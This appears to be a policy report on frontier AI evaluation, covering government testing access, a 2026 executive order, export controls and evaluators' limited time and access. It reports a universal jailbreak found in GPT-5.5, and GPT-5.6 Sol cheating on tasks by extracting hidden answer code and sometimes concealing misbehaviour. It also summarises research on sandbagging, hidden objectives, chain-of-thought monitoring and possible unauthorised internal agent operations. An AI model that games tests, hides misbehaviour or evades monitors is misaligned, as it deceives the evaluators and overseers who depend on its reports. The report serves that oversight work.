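Exemption 4 and section 41 both apply to information that came from outside the government. An institute's own conclusions should therefore be easier to obtain than the documents a developer supplied, unless they reveal those documents' contents. Officials can still withhold conclusions on other grounds, including national security. OpenAI's published terms for private evaluators are stricter than the two provisions because they also cover the evaluators' findings.

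### Access by consent

The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement included no minimum testing period and no consequences for a company that launched a model without submitting it. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

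In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. Legal secrecy may partly explain why developers trust CAISI with these versions, since few companies would want to give a small nonprofit a model that freely explains cyberattacks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some private evaluators get such versions too.

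The public has learned much less from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The institutes still published some findings, including joint US–UK reports in late 2024 on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. But after the two institutes found security weaknesses in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the resulting improvements on their own blogs (NIST, 2025). Companies have much more reason to publicize problems they have fixed than problems they haven't.

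AISI has had more trouble getting access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. Politico reported the following April that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute early access to their next models, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Cooperation has since improved, and in July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that included closer work with AISI, though it is not legally binding either.

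Developers can also choose between governments. In April 2026, AISI had access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, while the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, reportedly did not. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented and set by the labs case by case.

### What AISI could not check in GPT-5.5

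OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after AISI had tested the model's cyber abilities and safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, describes what followed. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release it widely and rely on safeguards that would refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users but allow some of them from vetted users.

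After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, and OpenAI launched the model without that check.

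Hashim objects that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked, and that no company has to act on what a government tester finds. Hashim does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and accepts that the repaired safeguards may have been robust. The objection seems right, although the voluntary arrangement did accomplish something. AISI found a serious flaw, OpenAI responded to it, and the public learned that nobody in government had verified the repair. Having no AISI testing would have been worse in all these respects.

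The episode also shows why a count of testing days can mislead. A finding usually leads to a change in the model or its safeguards, which also takes time to test. If an agreement covers only the first round of testing, a tester can do its job well and still be unable to say whether the released product is safe. Secrecy law could not give AISI the working copy of the final system it needed, or give OpenAI a reason to wait.

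### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit such models.

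Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but trusted partners may get a model well before the public does, so the government's head start on the public could be longer than 30 days. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would also comply with the order. The access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, much like a private evaluator's access.

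The order does little for CAISI, whose parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in work led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't help evaluators concerned about biological weapons or scheming. The order doesn't require anyone to publish results, but agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

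Section 3(c) also rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. The legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created either without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The order cites no such statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a statute that Congress had written for a different purpose.

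### Export controls and de facto licensing

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that export controls apply to an item. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing the government over the framework, and its *Complaint* (2026) states that no administration had ever used the export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

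Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of trusted partners that government agencies had chosen. On 30 June the bureau lifted the remaining controls on both models. Why it imposed the controls is still disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people blame Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models had more to do with it than any fear of the models. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had found a danger.

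Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. In July the administration approved a broad release.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system" in the title of a Lawfare article. That article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), focuses on what the public still does not know, such as which models the framework covers. Conner defends the label in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues there that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together had the same effect, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet,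 who gets it early and when the public may have it. In Conner's account, a request to OpenAI carried an implicit threat after what happened to Anthropic.

Conner is a critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion. Its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and by the end of the month considered that prediction confirmed.

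The label describes the effect better than the form. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, an application procedure and usually a way to appeal, whereas Anthropic got a letter and 90 minutes. The clearest evidence comes from two companies in a single month, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. Even so, Conner is right on the central point, that a developer that has watched the government switch off a rival's product will not treat the next request as optional. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

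None of this gave the testers any rights. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, power often lies with officials who lack expertise in evaluating models, and the officials who know most about it often have none. In the US, CAISI has agreements to test models, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department can stop a company from sharing them. A CAISI researcher who needed another week with a model, or a copy of its final safeguards, would still have to ask the developer or persuade someone more senior to pressure it.

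The order might not have settled the argument over GPT-5.5 either, even if it had been in force in April. Officials might have had the model earlier, but the order does not require a developer to resubmit a model after changing its safeguards, or to let anyone report whether the changes worked. The framework's detailed terms could fill those gaps, but the administration has not published them.

### Thirty records, none released

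The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and shared it only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff went over it with invited companies on 4 August. An official had told reporters that the government did not have to publicize the framework just because it was unclassified. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. Because the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's approval, it offers little leverage over Chinese developers.

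Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. An early response ran to 132 pages, but the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that it revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information also covered the decision in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

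Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government was still approving early users months after it lifted the controls on Anthropic, which supports Conner's view that June was more than a one-off.

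The government withheld the messages partly under Exemption 4, because it had derived the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. For the framework, it cited national security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and the exemption for privileged government communications, but not Exemption 4. Those grounds look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers classified information, yet the official in August reportedly described the framework as unclassified. The privilege exemption is meant for communications within the government, and the government had already gone through the framework with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on either point.

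The grounds for withholding matter more to the choice between contracts and statutes than the number of pages. With private evaluators, the usual worry is that a developer will use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result. Here the government is using its own exemptions to hide the rules of testing, and a developer could not waive those exemptions even if it wanted the rules published. Moving evaluation into government, or giving it a statutory basis, would not by itself lead to more disclosure.

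### Whether to put AISI on a statutory footing

British ministers have promised to give AISI a firmer legal position but do not appear to have done so. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. AISI is still part of Kyle's former department, and no act appears to have given it a right to test models.

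Kyle's two promises would serve different purposes. Independence from ministers would help AISI publish findings that the government found awkward, and would protect it from the kind of turmoil CAISI has been through. In 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly lined up a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to run CAISI, then changed its mind while the researcher was being onboarded. But independence would not give AISI models to test. It needs binding access for that, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in 2024 that AISI should have legal powers to obtain it.

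The main argument against changing AISI is that developers now give it models, and sometimes versions with weaker safeguards, partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. A company might be less candid with a regulator, sending its lawyers first and supplying only what the law required. This is a serious concern, and the voluntary system helped AISI find the flaw in GPT-5.5. But the argument is weaker against a narrow duty, such as requiring developers to let AISI retest safeguards they have changed because of its findings. Such a duty would have delayed OpenAI somewhat in April but done it little other harm.

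A harder problem for Britain is that most of the developers are American. If Parliament made testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, a developer could launch there late or not at all. The US government could also delay or block access. Under the June order, it may have a model to itself for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify as partners. The directive to Anthropic went further, barring "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using the models. On that wording, AISI's British researchers would have lost access, and if AISI had had a statutory right to test the models, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments.

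## What evaluators report about time and access, and how both affect results

AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 resembles many cases among private evaluators, who have reported short tests and missing information since 2023. Some of these limits probably changed their findings. A few experiments that varied what testers could see or do help show which limits matter most.

### Testing windows since 2023

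In March 2023 METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, reported on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in ways relevant to the tests. METR published its GPT-4o report in August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. Its report on o1-preview came out on launch day that September, but METR called the work preliminary and expected better tools to improve the model's performance.

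Outside evaluators' access to unreleased models in 2025 lasted from days to weeks. METR had early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini about three weeks before their release in April. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

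By September 2026, Anthropic was giving METR ten business days of API access (a software connection), both for Claude Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks how well its models do AI research. This was a sensible use of ten days, since METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself, but it made an independent assessment depend largely on the developer's own results.

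Readers can also conclude too much from short tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development, and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the testing confirmed the determination, but METR had written that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements can both be true, and METR may not have been the only source, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside tester, Frontier Design.

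Two other tests of Anthropic models in 2026 had different problems. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish the bound. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 that it had written on 23 September from API access and some information from Anthropic. By then METR had published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which covered the same version of the model with much more internal information. METR referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

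The table lists these tests alongside METR's reports on OpenAI models, including those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

| Date | Model | Evaluator | Time | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o3, o4-mini | METR | About three weeks | Early checkpoints | Simple agent software; more effort would probably have raised scores |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | — | Model, chain of thought, OpenAI's assurances | Conclusions relied partly on the assurances |
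| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo, AISI | Under a week | Pre-release model | Apollo was unsure what the low deception rates meant |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | — | Model, chain of thought, OpenAI's assurances | Assurances unverified; alignment not assessed |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | METR | — | API, a little extra information | No upper bound on abilities |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | — | Final and "railfree" versions, chain of thought, questionnaire | No robust measurement |
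| Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | Few tests of METR's own |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | API, information from Anthropic | Alignment and policy thresholds out of scope |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | — | API, some information from Anthropic | Written before METR finished its fuller assessment |

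The time evaluators get with unreleased models has not grown steadily. METR had longer with o3 in 2025 than with Opus 5.5 in 2026, although Opus 5.5 can attempt much longer tasks, which take longer to run and check. The information evaluators receive with a model has improved much more than the time they get to test it.

### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, and a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own agent software. METR still produced three very different estimates of the model's abilities and considered none of them robust.

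METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR runs a model on many tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To estimate *h* well, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, so that it can see the model go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing.

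GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results of treating them differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
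| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

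Whether to count cheating as success had mattered much less seven months earlier. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and counting its cheating as success would have raised this only to 3 hours 50 minutes. The newer model was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few attempts can change the estimate greatly.

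More time with the model would have solved part of this problem, because METR could have closed the loopholes that GPT-5.6 Sol used and run those tasks again. No evaluator can close every loophole in advance, since each model may find different ones. However, a law that doubled the testing window would not fix the shortage of long tasks. A person may need a full working week to complete one 40-hour task, and METR needs reliable estimates for many such tasks. With enough money and staff, it could do that work between releases, without access to anyone's unreleased model.

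METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than one based on a successful test and would fail if the model had broken the trend. In November 2025, METR had projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of no more than 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, even on aggressive assumptions. The June estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so they can't show whether the projection was sound.

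The difficulty goes beyond one model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Model access, information and time

Evaluators often describe their access as "limited", which could mean that they had three days, saw only the model's answers, or weren't told how the developer trained it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between model access, model information and evaluation time frame, so that readers can tell which was limited.

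They classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, along with seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access adds the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it works) and control over the objective used in fine-tuning.

Model information covers the training data, how the developer configures the released product, and the developer's internal tests and safety measures. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For internal tests, for example, it might only assert that nothing in them contradicts the evaluator's findings, describe its methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

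METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how access can affect results. OpenAI told METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed both statements were true without verifying them. If the second were false, METR's check of the model's chain of thought would have been much weaker evidence, and METR might not have been able to detect the mistake from outside.

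Charnock and colleagues think that one to three weeks is often only long enough to find obvious problems with existing tests. Longer windows let evaluators design new tests, fix broken ones and repeat runs. But they also require developers to assign staff to support the work and may delay the release, and the model may change a lot in the meantime.

They combine the three dimensions into access levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

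| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain of thought, a version without refusal training, and filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to filters |
| Information | Mostly basic, such as the system prompt and statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and product settings | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data |
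| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still black-box, though generous by current standards. METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 were half the minimum for the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless believe developers could offer AL2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they are weak.

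Deeper access can sometimes make up for limited time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities could calculate the chance of that answer directly, if they already know which answer to look for. But Charnock and colleagues warn that time and access are not true substitutes. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger may be almost impossible to find from outside, even with months to look. A short window also reduces the value of extra documents, because evaluators lack the time to read them.

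The access levels help describe an evaluation, but they don't establish how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues derived them from published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not test whether evaluators at AL2 find more problems than evaluators at AL1.

### What experiments show about deeper access

The easiest way to improve a test is to put more effort into elicitation. When METR first ran o1-preview in its standard agent software, the model did no better than the best public model of the time, but its performance improved substantially after METR adapted the software to it. Without the adaptation, METR might have reported that o1-preview was less capable than it was.

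More effort doesn't always help, though. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, its highest budget to that date, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. When it then tried OpenAI's own Codex agent software, the estimated time horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to less than an hour. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The Codex comparison is rough because METR couldn't run both setups on exactly the same tasks, but an evaluator with time for only one setup could still have been off by a factor of about three without knowing it.

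Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability and compared ways of bringing it out. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the version that hid its ability best. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that if a model holds back in a test, its developer could be misled into releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, monitoring or restrictions on who can use it.

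Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested the problem more directly in 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried but failed to reliably identify which ones. Tests that did not examine a model's internals failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that read the internals were more promising but still made mistakes. Fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models to full strength, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been holding back. Fine-tuning is therefore much more useful for finding out what a model can do than for determining whether it is deceiving people.

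Deeper access may also help evaluators anticipate attacks nobody has invented yet. Zora Che and colleagues tested models from which developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, using five attacks through the model's input and six that altered the model itself. The attacks that altered the model gave conservative estimates of how well new attacks through the input would work. An evaluator who can modify a model for a week may therefore learn something about what outsiders will be able to do after months of trying.

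The chain of thought mostly helps evaluators interpret behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that an AI monitor caught 95% of systematic cheating by a coding agent when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the agent's actions. An evaluator who reads the reasoning may also notice that a model has recognised the test. Without the reasoning, the evaluator can't distinguish a model that behaves well because it is being watched from one that would behave well anyway. Apollo had this concern about Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because some models can distinguish testing from real use.

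The experiment closest to a real audit comes from Anthropic. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and the successful teams searched the training data as well as studying the model's internals. Access to the data may therefore have mattered as much as white-box access to the model. That would be a problem for evaluators, because developers guard their data closely.

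These experiments provide good evidence for giving evaluators fine-tuning access and the chain of thought, and weaker evidence for giving them full access to internals. Most of the experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, which may be easier or harder to catch than a frontier model that developed the same tendency by accident. The experiments also provide little evidence about how time affects results. A direct test would be to give similar teams the same model and the same access for five, ten and 20 days. Without such a test, the case for any particular number of days depends on evaluators' judgement and on examples like o1-preview.

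### What a final checkpoint cannot show

An evaluator with a month of white-box access to a finished model could still miss what happened during its development. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also set itself up to run without permission inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, months before any outsider receives a copy.

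Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI offers some support for testing throughout training. Apollo reports that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for. An evaluator with several checkpoints, rather than only the last, could see when this tendency appeared and perhaps which part of training caused it, which is more useful to a developer trying to fix the problem.

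METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared such incidents. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says that answering this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation does not provide.

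METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR could use each company's most capable internal models and learn how the company was using them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It says this depth of access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

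Part of that conclusion depended on facts about the models' architecture. The companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. An outsider with only API access could not have established this. METR's pilot therefore suggests that its staff inside Anthropic may sometimes need an exception to the company's rule against sharing architecture.

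Release testing is still necessary. The public can misuse only models they can reach, so an evaluator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks needs the final model with its final safeguards. The GPT-5.5 case shows what happens when a tester doesn't get them. Embedded evaluation suits other risks, and developers could reasonably offer both. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and several co-authors, recommends continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends starting with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned. A quarterly schedule would also separate the evaluator's deadline from the launch date, which may be the simplest way to reduce the pressure on both sides.

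### Why access is not evidence

More access helps only if the evaluator can turn it into a finding that others can rely on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. For example, METR had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but its main measurement still failed.

The access was arguably still useful, because it let METR see that the measurement had failed. With only a final score, METR might have published 11.3 hours as the result. Good access can reduce false confidence even when it doesn't produce an answer, and an evaluator that reports "we could not measure this" has told the public something important. But a developer could also advertise the access while saying little about the failure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related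 point that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes having evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims, so that everyone knows beforehand what the access is for.

Developers reviewed many of the field reports before publication, which weakens them as evidence. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summaries on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, and that it understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The published complaints about time and access are probably genuine, since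 developers had little reason to add them, but stronger complaints may have been removed during review.

The reports also cover the developers most willing to be tested. METR's list of model evaluations, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 5.5, includes 12 done in partnership with a developer, all of them on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the spring pilot, but neither appears among those partnerships. An evaluator whom a developer turned away has no testing window to report, and one who got two days with a model may have decided the results weren't worth publishing.

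## Cases in which confidentiality limited what was published or said

Evaluators often can't describe what a confidentiality agreement kept out of a report, because doing so would breach the agreement. In four cases since January 2025, enough information has become public to show who limited what was published or said, and on what grounds.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with several hundred original mathematics problems, many hard enough to take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers could not train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the benchmark's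 paper.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, writing on the forum LessWrong as Meemi, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark had not known that OpenAI funded it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell its contributors.

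A private contract barred Epoch from speaking earlier without OpenAI's consent. For about a month, most people who read about o3's score did not know that OpenAI already had most of the test when it announced the result. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to write problems if they had known the work was for OpenAI.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the lower score, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The secrecy concerned a conflict of interest, not a test result, but readers needed to know about the conflict to decide how far to trust the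 result.

### The process behind METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed the four companies between 16 February and 16 March, then wrote a private report for each. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, but none had a right to approve the report itself. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

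A company could also withdraw from the pilot, without anyone announcing that it had taken part, at any point before it approved any of its information for the public report. It could apparently do this after reading METR's private report and deciding that the findings were too awkward. The four companies in the public report did not withdraw, but readers can't tell whether another company did.

Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag each one, so a reader might see one example supporting a claim and not know that METR had several.

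METR says it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions partly because it needed good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

A reader commenting on METR's post concludes that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right about the pilot, but the reader also says METR dropped unflattering claims to preserve relationships, which overstates what METR admitted. Most careful authors would drop a claim they could not defend. It is harder to know whether METR would have been as strict with an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

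The missing comparisons between companies are probably the greater loss. METR had examined four rivals' internal models and monitoring in the same month, and hardly anyone else could have said which company had the weakest safeguards. A regulator or someone choosing where to work would have wanted to know. But some of the companies might have refused to take part if the exercise had ranked them.

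METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported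 being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The rule was OpenAI's policy on sensitive information, which can restrict employees more tightly than a contract restricts an outside evaluator. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the suspected breach and chose the penalty.

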